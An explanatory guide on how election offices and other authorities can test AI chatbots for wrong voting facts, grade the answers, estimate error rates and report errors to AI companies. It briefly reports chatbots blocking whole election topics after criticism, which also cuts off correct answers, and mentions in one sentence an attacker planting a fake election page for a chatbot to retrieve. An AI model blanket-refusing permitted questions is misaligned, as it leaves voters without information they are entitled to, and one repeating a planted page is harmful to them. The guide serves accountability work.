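# How outside authorities get errors corrected in deployed AI systems

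## How AI products come to state official facts wrongly

AI chatbots and the AI summaries above search results now answer many questions on which an outside body, such as an election office or a regulator, has the authoritative answer, and they sometimes get them wrong. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five AI models on common voter questions, an exercise the organisers described in the Las Vegas Sun. Four of the five said that registration in Nevada closed weeks before Election Day, PBS reported, although the state has allowed people to register on the day they vote since 2019. A Nevadan who believed them could have given up on voting while still able to register.

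Those models are long out of date, and the products have improved. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI summaries in autumn 2025, and in none of the 402 responses collected early in 2026, though at least 79 of those were only lists of links, with no statements to get wrong. Chatbots still make errors on harder questions. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models voter questions in June 2026 about ten US states, chosen partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute. About 12% of the English answers were false or outdated, and another 16% were unclear or left out something a voter would need.

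The two results are compatible. States United mostly asked basic questions, such as the date of the primary, while de la Fuente and colleagues also asked what happens when the signature on a mail ballot doesn't match. Errors now seem most common where a rule is new, conditional or local.

### The model and the product

A chatbot is a product, and an AI model is one part of it. The model takes in text and generates more text, a fragment at a time. Its weights, which are numbers set during training, store what it has learned. The company adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. The company usually also adds retrieval, which fetches documents or data when the user asks a question so that the model can answer from them. People use the chatbot through an interface, which is an app or web page.

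A model's developer is the company that trains it, and its deployer is the organisation that offers it to users in a product. Often one company is both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. But developers also rent out their models through interfaces that let another firm's software send text to the model and get text back. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant largely on OpenAI's models. If an election office finds a wrong deadline in Copilot, the fault is in Microsoft's product but may come from OpenAI's training.

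The same model can also answer well in one product and badly in another. The organisers of the 2024 test queried the models through developer interfaces, which they noted do not always give the same answers as the chatbots' own websites. De la Fuente and colleagues used such interfaces for five of their six models, and caution that these may lack the system prompts, filters and election safeguards of the consumer apps. ChatGPT, for example, now shows US voters information that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials, according to an October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The update describes this only as a ChatGPT feature, so users of other companies' products that run on the same model may not see it.

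### One question, from keyboard to answer

Suppose a voter in Harrison County, West Virginia, types "When is the last day to register?" The question has no single answer because each state sets its own deadline, though federal law bars states from closing registration more than 30 days before an election. Movement Advancement Project's *Voter Registration Deadlines* lists 22 states, plus Washington DC, that register voters on Election Day, and another 22 that close registration 16 to 30 days before it. North Dakota does not require registration.

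The interface determines what the model receives along with the question. It may send the user's location or earlier chats, or only the typed words. If it sends only the typed words, a voter who names a county but not the state may get an answer about the wrong place. Kris Warner, West Virginia's secretary of state, said in ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026) that seven states besides his own have a Harrison County, including Indiana and Texas, and that a voter who leaves out the state is "not going to get the right information". A good product would ask which state the user means. In 2024 tests by Democracy Reporting International, chatbots often responded to ambiguous questions by assuming one meaning, sometimes a clearly wrong one.

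The system prompt, which comes before the user's question, might give today's date or require a web search before any answer about voting. Leaving out such details can cause errors. A model has no clock, so if nothing in its input gives the date, its output tends to reflect the period its training data came from. That may be part of why DeepSeek V4 Pro treated the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 responses in the June 2026 test, though de la Fuente and colleagues counted these errors without tracing each to a cause.

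The next step, retrieval, does not always happen. When it does, the system sends out a search query and adds the pages or extracts it gets back to the text from which the model generates its answer. All six models had web search available in June 2026, but some answers cited no sources, probably because the model had skipped the search. Only a third of those answers were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were.

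A search can also bring back an outdated page, such as an old PDF that an election office never took down. Pages can go out of date quickly. On 8 May 2026 a Montana judge blocked a state law, Senate Bill 490, and the Montana Association of Clerks & Recorders (2026) had to tell voters which registration hours now applied to an election on 2 June. Any page still showing the hours under the blocked law was then wrong, even if it had been accurate the day before.

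AI products can misread even a good official page. A consumer alert from the California Department of Justice (2026) gives 18 May 2026 as the last day to register, and its next sentence explains that people can still register after that date at their county elections office. An answer based only on the first sentence would cite an official source but mislead eligible voters who missed that date. States United cites a study commissioned by The New York Times in early 2026, in which 37% to 56% of Google's AI summaries, depending on the model, made claims that their cited sources did not support. The study used general questions, so the rate for election questions could be higher or lower.

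When retrieval finds nothing useful, the model answers from its weights. Legal changes made after training ended are missing from them, and changes made shortly before are thinly covered, since the old rule may appear on thousands of pages and the new one on a handful. Minnesota changed its law in 2024 to let any adult US citizen witness an absentee ballot, but two years later models still frequently answered that the witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. The weights also don't store each state's deadline in a table, where a missing entry would be blank, so the model generates a plausible date whether or not it learned the right one. The wrong election dates that Democracy Reporting International recorded were invented in this way.

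Finally, the interface that displays the answer can remove information from it. In February 2026, halfway through States United's study, Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links. Until then, 55.6% of the summaries had mentioned the state's official election site, but the lists had no prose that could mention it.

It is hard to tell from outside which of these stages failed. De la Fuente and colleagues found one useful clue: whether different models fail together. On Arizona questions, no model exceeded 70% accuracy and the best and worst were only 23 points apart, so they suspect that all the models lacked current information that was easy to find. On Ohio questions, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, which looks more like a difference between the models. They ran each question only once per model and language, so these gaps are approximate.

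### Four kinds of error

A *false* answer contains something that was never true. For example, Muse Spark, Meta's model, twice gave the date of the 2026 general election as 4 November, when the correct date was 3 November.

An *outdated* answer used to be right. Arizona gave voters in federal elections five business days after Election Day to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, until a temporary law covering 2024 to 2026 changed that to five calendar days. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old rule. In November 2026 the deadline was Sunday the 8th, but the old rule put it on Tuesday the 10th, so a voter who trusted the outdated answer could have missed the deadline by two days.

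An *incomplete* answer is correct at its core, but a person who follows it can still fail. De la Fuente and colleagues counted an answer as incomplete if the omission could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. Incomplete answers are now the most common kind of error in their data, and they account for roughly 64% of the drop in quality when the same questions were asked in Spanish. States United also found that ChatGPT left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time when asked who was running for governor, though the same round of testing found no false statements.

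The last kind of error is an answer that is right for somewhere else. Newsday reported that the New York attorney general's office tested several chatbots before the 2024 election, and one answered that a voter in Kings County could vote early at any poll site in the county. That is the rule in most of New York State, but Kings County is Brooklyn, and New York City assigns each voter particular early-voting sites. An answer like this can link to an accurate official page, which makes it unusually convincing.

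These categories can overlap. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's entry for Nevada lists a deadline of 28 days before the election for registration by mail, a later deadline for online registration, and same-day registration as well. "Four weeks before" is therefore correct for registration by mail, incomplete as general advice, and false as the last day to register. Sorting errors this way is still useful because each kind suggests a different cause. An outdated answer probably comes from an old page or old training data. An answer that is right for somewhere else suggests that the product never established where the user was.

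### Why a chatbot is harder to correct than a page

A newspaper that prints a wrong deadline can amend the article and has a place to publish the correction. A web page is even easier to correct. VoteAmerica's *Voter registration deadlines* keeps state deadlines in one list, with a form at the top for reporting mistakes. Once someone edits an entry, every later visitor sees the new text.

A chatbot generates each answer afresh rather than displaying a stored entry, so its answers vary between runs even when the question does not. In an early test, the Bipartisan Policy Center asked ChatGPT three times who may vote in Illinois, and two of the three answers included a mental-competence condition that the other left out. Small changes in the question affect the answers more. Utah asks mail voters to write four identification digits on their ballot, but a ballot without them can still count if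 the signature matches. When asked directly about this rule, models mentioned the signature fallback in 10 of 12 responses. In 36 responses to broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the digits, and 4 of those explained the fallback. An official who tried the direct question might reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong.

Answers may also depend on who is asking. Researchers studying this for US elections told Hsu that it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

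Many products use the same model, and each deployer adds its own system prompt and retrieval, so correcting an error in one product does not remove it from the others. Wrong answers also spread outside the product. In 2024, users shared false ballot deadlines from Grok, the assistant on X, across several social networks, according to a letter from secretaries of state that the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) published. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* describes AI companies as constantly tinkering with their models, so an answer that is correct now may be wrong a few months later.

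### Who counts as an outside authority

An outside authority is a body independent of the deployer that has legal responsibility for a fact or recognised expertise in it. Often a body has one without the other.

Legal responsibility for an official fact belongs to whoever makes or administers the rule. States United argues for using official election sites because the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so a change appears there first. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* (2026) puts the number of election jurisdictions in the United States at more than 10,000. Several bodies can share responsibility for one fact. A legislature sets the date, a court may suspend it, and the election office carries out the result. In 2025 a court ruled that Pennsylvania could not reject a mail ballot merely because the voter had misdated the envelope,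 but in June 2026 every model tested still gave the old rule in at least one language.

Expertise doesn't give an organization the power to set official facts. A medical society cannot decree what a blood test result means. People trust its guidance because its members know the evidence, and new evidence can overturn it. Democracy Works probably knows registration deadlines across the whole country better than any single state office does, but it has no power to set one. OpenAI makes the same distinction about its own data partners, saying that election officials "remain the authority on voting rules and certified results". The New York attorney general falls somewhere in between, with legal powers to protect voters but no role in assigning their polling places. Her office could show that the Brooklyn answer was wrong, but the election authorities were responsible for stating the rule that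 made it wrong.

The offices legally responsible for official information sometimes get it wrong. In October 2025, the North Carolina State Board of Elections disclosed that county boards might have wrongly told several hundred voters that they had registered too late (*Some NC Voters May Have Received “Late Voter Registration” Notice in Error*, 2025). The following May, absentee voters in Lincoln County, Montana, received a note with their ballots telling them to sign the ballot itself, which is incorrect and could reveal how they voted. The county's election administrator said the note had come from the Montana secretary of state (Shindledecker, *Mistake, misinformation sow confusion among Lincoln County voters*, 2026). A chatbot can therefore give voters wrong information even when it accurately repeats what the responsible office said.

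## Showing that an answer is wrong

Official sources can be wrong too, so an authority that wants a chatbot corrected should first check its own rule. Then it has to show that the chatbot gives the wrong answer, and one screenshot is rarely enough. The company can reply that the answer was a fluke, that nobody asks the question that way, or that the product has changed since. The authority can answer most of these objections with a small, careful test.

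### Designing the test

For example, most models tested in June gave an outdated deadline for fixing a mismatched signature in Arizona. A county election office might want that corrected.

To show that an AI system gives voters wrong answers, testers first need questions that voters really ask. For the January 2024 test in which most models got Nevada's registration deadline wrong, Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*) took questions from local election offices' FAQ pages and lists of common misconceptions. The officials and other experts on their panel added more. An election office has an even better source in the questions people ask by phone.

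A test of an AI system's answers should leave out trick questions, or at least count them separately, because a combined score can misrepresent how the system does on both trick and ordinary questions. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote a second set of questions around false or misleading claims about elections. The six models rejected the claim in 91% of their English answers, but only 71% of their English answers to ordinary voter questions were accurate and complete.

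The office should write down the correct answer before it reads the chatbot's answers, because a fluent wrong answer can be persuasive. For Arizona, the reference answer would give the number of days, the resulting calendar date, the statute, the elections the statute covers and the date someone last checked the answer. That last date matters because a court can change a rule during a test. De la Fuente and colleagues also listed exceptions and expected changes in the law.

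Next, the office should vary the wording. Models that explained Utah's ballot rule well when asked about it directly often left it out of answers to broader questions. Fortune (2025) reports that an MIT study of 16 million election answers found chatbots sensitive to steering, so a leading question can produce an error that a neutral one would not. The Arizona office might ask for the deadline directly, ask generally how mail voting works, and ask as a worried voter would: "The county says my signature doesn't match. How long do I have?" It should also test the other languages its voters use. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked in Spanish whether people could vote by mail in a given state, 42% of the answers were complete and accurate, 35 percentage points lower than in English.

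Testers should run each wording several times, starting a new conversation each time because earlier messages can affect later answers. They should use the same product as the public, under ordinary conditions. States United used the free version of ChatGPT without logging in, and opened Google in a private browser window to keep past searches from influencing the result. Testers should also set their location to the right state and record that location with the date, time and product name.

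Finally, the office should save every answer in full, including its links, because the evidence can disappear quickly. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post reviewed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots had made for addresses across the country. After the Post contacted the companies, OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots responded to such requests, so anyone who tried to reproduce the errors afterwards might not have been able to.

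The links can also help explain an error. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, and its citation led the Post to a small, partly AI-generated website with the same mistake. But a link to an official page doesn't show that an answer is right. The two most accurate models in the June test were GPT-5.5, with 95% of its citations going to government sites, and Gemini, with only 38%.

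### Grading the answers

Two people should grade each answer separately, because even experts disagree. In the 2024 test, a majority of graders judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, but at least one grader objected to 63%. An office that relied on one strict official could therefore report a noticeably higher error rate than one that relied on a lenient official.

Some of that disagreement came from the method. Angwin and colleagues had teams of two to six people grade answers together in front of a shared screen, voting aloud or by show of hands. The models' names were visible, which they acknowledge may have influenced the votes. The teams also struggled to agree on what "biased" meant. An authority can avoid most of these problems by hiding the product's name, having people grade alone and checking only facts for which it has a reference answer.

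The rubric should define each kind of error in writing. De la Fuente and colleagues marked an answer as inaccurate if it contradicted the reference answer, invented a requirement or presented a conditional outcome as automatic. They put outdated rules and dates in a separate category, and refusals to answer in another. An AI model first flagged possible errors, then seven analysts assigned the grades. Analysts later regraded 300 answers as a check.

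De la Fuente and colleagues used an AI model to grade all the answers to their loaded questions. In a manual check of 5% of the grades, the model was between 92% and 100% accurate. That is good enough for counting how often chatbots reject a conspiracy theory, but it may not be good enough for measuring an error rate of 7% or 8%, because the grader's own mistakes could be just as common.

Journalists have used expert grading on a much larger scale. In June and July 2025, staff from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to news questions, according to a toolkit from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. They found a significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers. They graded accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, according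 to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The project followed a BBC study published in February 2025, and EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

These graders knew their subject, but they had a stake in the result. The full BBC/EBU report criticizes AI assistants for reducing traffic to publishers. An election office has less to gain from a bad result, though it is still judging answers about its own rules. The best remedy is to let others check the work. Angwin and colleagues sent each company the questions, its product's answers, the experts' ratings and the definitions used for those ratings, and published the full dataset.

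### Why published error rates range from 0% to 90%

Published tests of chatbots on elections have produced failure rates from zero to 90%. Much of that spread comes from choices the testers made.

The choice of rubric alone can more than double the share of answers judged wrong. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI researchers put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% failed. The broadcasters' results show a similar gap, with major accuracy problems in 20% of answers, less than half the headline figure. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, which *Journalism.co.uk*'s *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* attributes mainly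 to poor sourcing.

Incorrect answers can differ widely in how serious they are. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, asked five models 77 questions in July 2024 for a study of voting with a disability. CDT (2024) found incorrect information in more than a third of the answers, ranging from broken web links to wrong registration deadlines. An error report will be more convincing if it separates mistakes that could cause someone to lose a vote from those that would only waste their time.

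Missing answers can be miscounted as wrong ones. In the Post's review, 48% of the chatbots' guides didn't say which congressional district an address was in. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one. So about 11% of all the guides named the wrong district (22% of the remaining 52%), and about 41% named the right one. Futurism nevertheless put the words "A nearly 48-percent error rate" above its article on the review, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026).

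ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the fewest wrong districts only because they usually named none. A guide with no district is incomplete, but it won't send a voter to study the wrong candidates. Leaving out the district can be caution or failure, depending on what else the answer offered, so an authority should report missing answers separately from wrong ones.

Longer answers also tend to do worse. States United counted an answer as inaccurate if any verifiable claim in it was wrong, which is reasonable because a voter might act on any of them. Under that rule, an answer with ten claims, each 97% likely to be right, has about a 26% chance of being counted as inaccurate, assuming the errors are independent. Angwin and colleagues found that the inaccurate answers in their test were longer on average. All five models gave four to six steps for registering in Nevada, and every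 answer contained an error.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states where problems were likely, and warn against treating their results as typical of the whole country. Forum AI asked about news and politics as well as voting. Before Scotland's election in May 2026, researchers cited by Democracy Works found that chatbots answered 34% of election questions incorrectly. Those questions covered candidates, identification rules and the election date.

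Even products that do well on procedure can struggle with questions about candidates, so an authority that asks only about deadlines would miss these errors. States United found that ChatGPT's lists of candidates for attorney general were incomplete 35.7% of the time, and its lists for governor were incomplete more often. Arizona accounted for much of the problem, because it had at least nine declared candidates for governor and people were still filing to run.

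Test results also go out of date. The 2024 tests covered models that few people use now. Even a test from June 2026 may not match what voters saw in the autumn, because OpenAI announced on 20 October that official voting information was live in ChatGPT across the United States. Chara Podimata, one of the MIT researchers, argued for repeating long-running studies at every future election, Fortune reported. For a single authority, it's more practical to save a set of questions and run it again whenever a rule or a product changes.

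States United tested the products twice. In autumn 2025, it asked three basic questions about six states and found error rates of 7% to 8% among the 497 answers. Early in 2026, it asked a longer list of questions, including the original three, about only three of those states and found no errors. The products probably improved, because the second list was harder and should have raised the error rate. But the second round could have missed some errors because it dropped three states and Google had begun replacing its summaries with lists of links.

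### Developer interfaces and public products

Companies often object that testers used the wrong product. Many researchers send their questions through a developer interface, which lets software ask hundreds of questions and log the answers. That interface may lack the safeguards in the public app or website.

After Angwin and colleagues tested models this way in 2024, Meta's spokesperson called their analysis "meaningless" because the public would use the Meta AI chatbot, not the underlying Llama 2 model. Meta put the same questions to its chatbot and reported that most answers directed users to official information. Google made a milder version of this argument about Gemini. Anthropic had just announced a pop-up that would send Claude users with election questions to TurboVote, a voter information site run by Democracy Works. The company told the testers that the pop-up would not appear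 through the developer interface.

The testers replied that other firms build apps and websites on these interfaces, so voters may be using the models without knowing it. Llama 2, for instance, was available through the chatbot services Poe and Perplexity Labs. The testers also pointed out that researchers commonly use such interfaces to compare models.

The companies are right that results from the developer interface and the public chatbot can differ greatly. AlgorithmWatch, a German research organisation, tested Gemini before three German state elections in 2024 and found that 45% to 60% of its answers through the developer interface were inaccurate. The public Gemini chatbot, however, was extremely effective at blocking election questions, so quoting 60% as the error rate voters faced there would have been badly wrong.

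The testers are also right about third-party products. Even in the public product, a safeguard doesn't necessarily correct the answer. Anthropic's pop-up gave users a better source, but it would not correct a wrong deadline shown beside it. Meta replied about where its answers sent people, but not about whether the answers were accurate. In the 2026 voter guides, Schaul and Duncan found that warnings and links to official tools were usually less prominent than the hundreds of words of supposed facts, and often appeared below them.

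It makes sense for an authority to test both the developer interface and the public product. It can run several hundred questions through the interface to find likely errors, then enter the questions that failed into the public product by hand. It should also re-enter some that were answered correctly, since the public product can fail where the interface did not. If an error appears in the public product, the authority should complain to that product's deployer. An error that appears only through the interface is still worth reporting to the developer, but the authority shouldn't claim that users of the developer's own chatbot have seen it.

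### How many answers are enough

One saved wrong answer proves that a product gave it. Showing that a product *doesn't* make an error takes far more evidence.

Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer with probability *p* each time. The chance that *n* independent answers are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians reject a value of *p* if it would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest error rate that survives is therefore the solution to

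(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Thirty correct answers are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%, and 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. The approximation fails for very short runs, but the exact equation still works. After one correct answer, the error rate could be as high as 95%, so an official who asks once and gets the right deadline has learned very little about how often the system is wrong.

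No errors were found in States United's 402 answers from early 2026. If all of them had been usable, that result would put the true error rate below about 0.75%. Excluding the 79 answers known to be only lists of links leaves 323 and raises the upper limit to about 0.9%.

The private-browser searches returned more such lists, and their number can be calculated from States United's percentages. ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88.2% of its answers about the nearest polling place, 33.6% of its other answers and 39.4% overall. Those percentages fit counts of 15 out of 17, 48 out of 143 and 63 out of 160, so there were 160 ChatGPT answers. The same method gives 81 written summaries from Google, which brings the total to 241 answers with prose and leaves 161 lists of links. The average number of links in each kind of answer implies a total of about 3,477, close to the 3,481 that States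 United counted. With 241 usable answers, the limit is about 1.2%.

Even that limit is probably too low, because the formula assumes independent answers, and States United asked the same questions about the same states many times. A model that has learned a date for Michigan's primary, right or wrong, will probably repeat it, so the tenth answer adds much less information than the first. If each of the roughly 30 combinations of question and state counts as one observation, the limit rises to about 10%.

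The 10% limit is too pessimistic because answers do vary between runs, so the true limit lies between 1.2% and 10%. The improvement since autumn still looks real. The combined error rate then was about 7.6%, and a product with that rate would answer 30 independent questions without an error only about one time in eleven, and would almost never answer 241 without one. These estimates apply only to the questions that States United asked.

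Small samples make high error rates uncertain too. GPT-4 did best in the 2024 test, with 5 of its 26 answers (19%) judged inaccurate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 39%. Three of the other models had error rates above 60%, so GPT-4's lead over them was probably real. Angwin and colleagues acknowledge that the differences among those three were too small to be meaningful.

The Arizona office only wants to show that one specific error keeps happening, so it doesn't need hundreds of answers. If a chatbot gives the old deadline one time in ten, ten tries have about a 65% chance of catching the error at least once, and thirty tries have about a 96% chance. Ten runs of each of the three wordings would therefore be a reasonable test of one product. If 12 of the 30 answers gave the old deadline, the office could report an error rate of 40%, with a range of roughly 23% to 59%.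 It should also give the result for each wording. If the direct question produced no errors and the worried voter's question produced nine, the company would know to start by investigating the worried voter's wording.

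## Reporting the error: where to send it and what to include

Once the Arizona office has its thirty answers, it has to get them to someone who can change the product. Most AI companies take reports of factual errors through the same feedback buttons that every user has, and mostly don't accept them through their better-organised security programmes. The office will probably have to try more than one route, and its report has to make sense to someone who knows nothing about mail ballots.

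### Feedback buttons and forms

Google, Perplexity and Anthropic clearly accept reports of factual errors. Each of Google's AI summaries has a thumbs-down icon below it. A user who clicks it can choose "Report a problem", pick a category and add details in a text box. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* lists inaccuracy among the reasons to use the icon. Google also receives the user's latest search and its results, so the office doesn't have to describe them.

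Perplexity, an AI search company, puts a flag icon below each answer and also takes reports by email or support ticket. In *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?*, Gomez lists misinformation and outdated information among the problems the company looks for. She asks for a link to the query, a description of the error and the expected result, which is close to what an authority would want to send.

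Anthropic asks people to email its user-safety address about outputs that are "potentially inaccurate, biased, or harmful". It also offers a thumbs-down button for wrong answers from Claude. Email is better for an authority because the authority can attach its evidence and keep a copy of what it sent.

OpenAI's position is less clear. ChatGPT also has a thumbs-down button, but OpenAI tells people reporting a conversation to select "Safety or Legal concern", and its instructions cover material that may break its terms of use or the law. A wrong deadline from ChatGPT itself doesn't obviously break either. OpenAI's web form, *Report Content*, has the same limits, but people who use it should at least get confirmation that OpenAI has received their report.

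The *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), which OpenAI filed with Brazil's electoral court in August, lists measures that can follow a user's report, such as warnings, account restrictions, or limits on sharing a conversation or a custom version of ChatGPT. These measures make sense against a person who misuses ChatGPT, but none of them would correct a wrong answer.

One useful exception is OpenAI's Model Quality team, which the company says may review websites that people report and filter out unreliable ones, so that ChatGPT doesn't rely on them in future. That would suit an error like ChatGPT's in Burke County, Georgia, where the website it cited had the same mistake. An office that traces an error to a bad website should name the site in its report.

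### Security programmes

Many AI companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. These programmes offer much of what an election office would want when reporting an error. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days, then investigates and tells the reporter about notable progress. But its policy excludes "hallucinations", which are things a model makes up.

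OpenAI explained in the 2024 rules of its security bounty that problems with a model's behaviour "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That reasoning is fair for a general tendency to invent facts, but less convincing for a wrong registration deadline, where an authority can supply the question, the wrong answer and the right one.

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second bounty for safety problems. It mainly covers attacks on AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's own information and ways around account restrictions. OpenAI may also reward other flaws, case by case, if they create "direct paths to user harm" and have a discrete remedy (OpenAI, 2026). A wrong deadline could arguably fit that description, but none of OpenAI's examples resembles one.

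A 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also excludes factually inaccurate responses, because the company's AI products have their own reporting channel. When Google launched a separate AI bounty later that year, its security managers again asked people to report content problems through in-product feedback, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

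Microsoft is more accommodating. Under its *Copilot Bounty Program*, people can report problems with the content of Copilot's answers through the same portal as security flaws, using the label "AI derived harm", though Microsoft doesn't normally pay for these reports. Microsoft's rules for a related bounty in early 2026 listed inaccurate and factually incorrect answers among these content issues. An official who types "/id" into Copilot gets a conversation ID to put in the report. This is probably the best public route for reporting an error in Copilot, although Microsoft gives no reply time.

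Microsoft also tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI. An election office usually can't tell where a wrong deadline in Copilot came from, so it should report the error to Microsoft and send OpenAI a copy.

### A portal for governments

OpenAI has one route that only public authorities can use, a portal called Kodex that takes official requests and requires a verified government account. OpenAI describes it on a help page about Brazil's 2026 elections, but most of the instructions are general, so an American election office could probably use the portal too.

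The portal has two main paths, one for removing content and one for obtaining user data. A report of a wrong deadline fits neither. Removing one saved conversation wouldn't stop ChatGPT from giving the next voter the same answer. That leaves "Quick Question", a free-text box for general questions about compliance and procedure. It's an odd place for an error report, but OpenAI says it will respond through the portal and doesn't say the same about the thumbs-down button.

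The filing in Brazil suggests that legal force matters more than expertise in how quickly OpenAI handles a report. OpenAI gives priority to orders from the electoral courts and aims to respond by the deadline in the order. Reports from the public go into the standard queue. OpenAI gave the court its deadlines for reports from users, parties and candidates but blacked them out in the public version, so the people who send those reports can't see them. An election office that sends a correction without an order has no deadline to rely on, unless a law sets one.

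OpenAI has a separate complaint form for UK users, but it covers only alleged breaches of Britain's Online Safety Act.

### Contacts, open letters and the press

An official who already knows someone at the company can bypass the usual reporting channel. Small offices rarely have such a contact, but their national associations might. Before the 2024 election, OpenAI (2024) worked with the National Association of Secretaries of State, and ChatGPT directed people who asked certain voting questions to the association's site, CanIVote.org. In 2026 OpenAI was in touch with that association and the National Association of State Election Directors, mainly to brief officials on cyber defence. Someone in those conversations could probably pass on an error report, but OpenAI's election page lists no contact for officials who find a wrong answer.

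Where ChatGPT displays voting information from Democracy Works, the office should also contact Democracy Works, which may be able to correct the entry itself.

An authority should find its contact well before it has an urgent error to report, and send a test message to check that someone still reads what arrives there. In 2022 Brazil briefly banned the messaging app Telegram because the electoral court had been emailing an outdated address that nobody checked, according to Anchor Change's *The opposite of America's AI problem is happening in Brazil*. The court has had agreements with the major social media platforms since 2018, but Courthouse News reported that the court had no similar agreement with OpenAI and would probably not have one in time for the 2026 election.

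If private messages fail, an authority can go public. The secretaries of state who complained about Grok's false ballot deadlines in 2024 published their letter. Journalists can also get a company's attention on their own. ChatGPT stopped answering some election questions after Sky News reported that its answers were wrong, according to Tech.co's *ChatGPT Shirks Election Questions After Inaccurate Answers*.

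That case also shows the risk of relying on publicity. The company decides how to respond, and the quickest response may be to block the topic, which stops correct answers as well as wrong ones. A public letter should therefore include the right answer and ask that the product give it.

### Security coordinators and incident databases

Some organisations take reports about any company's AI. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and software makers deal with security vulnerabilities, including those that affect several companies. The AI Incident Database collects cases of harm reported in the news.

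Whether these bodies will take a wrong deadline depends on what they call it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define four common terms:

- A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. This is the broadest term.
- An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.
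- A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use this word.
- A *vulnerability* is also a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but it is the word security professionals use for threats to software.

A chatbot that keeps giving the wrong registration deadline has a flaw, if accuracy about voting rules counts as an implicit policy. The flaw is a hazard even if no voter has relied on the answer yet. If someone misses the chance to vote because of it, that is an incident. Security staff would probably call it a vulnerability only if an attacker could exploit it, for example by publishing a fake election page for the chatbot to find.

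CERT/CC handles reports of security vulnerabilities, so it would probably reject a report that a chatbot gave a wrong deadline. The AI Incident Database is a better fit once the press has covered the case. Neither can change the chatbot, but a public record can help the next office that finds the same error by showing that the company's product has made it before.

### One report for several companies

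An office that wanted the outdated Arizona rule corrected in every product would have to contact each company separately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even those whose models could plausibly have the same problem.

FLARE-AI is an open-source system that lets people write one report and send it to several recipients. Its designers surveyed 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security bodies, incident databases and other organisations. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

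They found five recurring problems:

1. Reporting routes are hard to find. Many AI researchers didn't know about the ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.
2. The systems accept different kinds of problem and classify them in incompatible ways.
3. They collect different information, and often miss details that a company needs to investigate.
4. Reports often don't reach everyone the flaw affects, and the systems have no common format for sharing them.
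5. Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as child sexual abuse imagery.

All of these problems except the fifth arise with a wrong deadline. Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Nine have some way of making a report public, and 8 coordinate with other organisations. The forms range from 7 fields (OpenAI's security bounty) to 53 (an AI incident database at MITRE, a US nonprofit).

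These totals make the situation look better than it is for an election office. Four of the 12 systems belong to AI developers, and three of those are for security vulnerabilities. The fourth is OpenAI's content form, which doesn't allow anonymity, has no route to publication and involves no coordination with other organisations. The survey also left out thumbs-down buttons, which most companies want people to use to report factual errors.

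FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? If it does, the system refuses the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. It sorts all other reports into four types based on the first two answers. For example, a wrong deadline that hasn't yet harmed anyone, and that an attacker couldn't use, would be a hazard report.

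The reporter then sees only the questions that apply. Six fields are required, and the longest version of the form has 30. At the end, the system suggests recipients based on the answers, such as the model's developer and an incident database, and the reporter chooses among them. Each recipient gets a structured file that its software can read.

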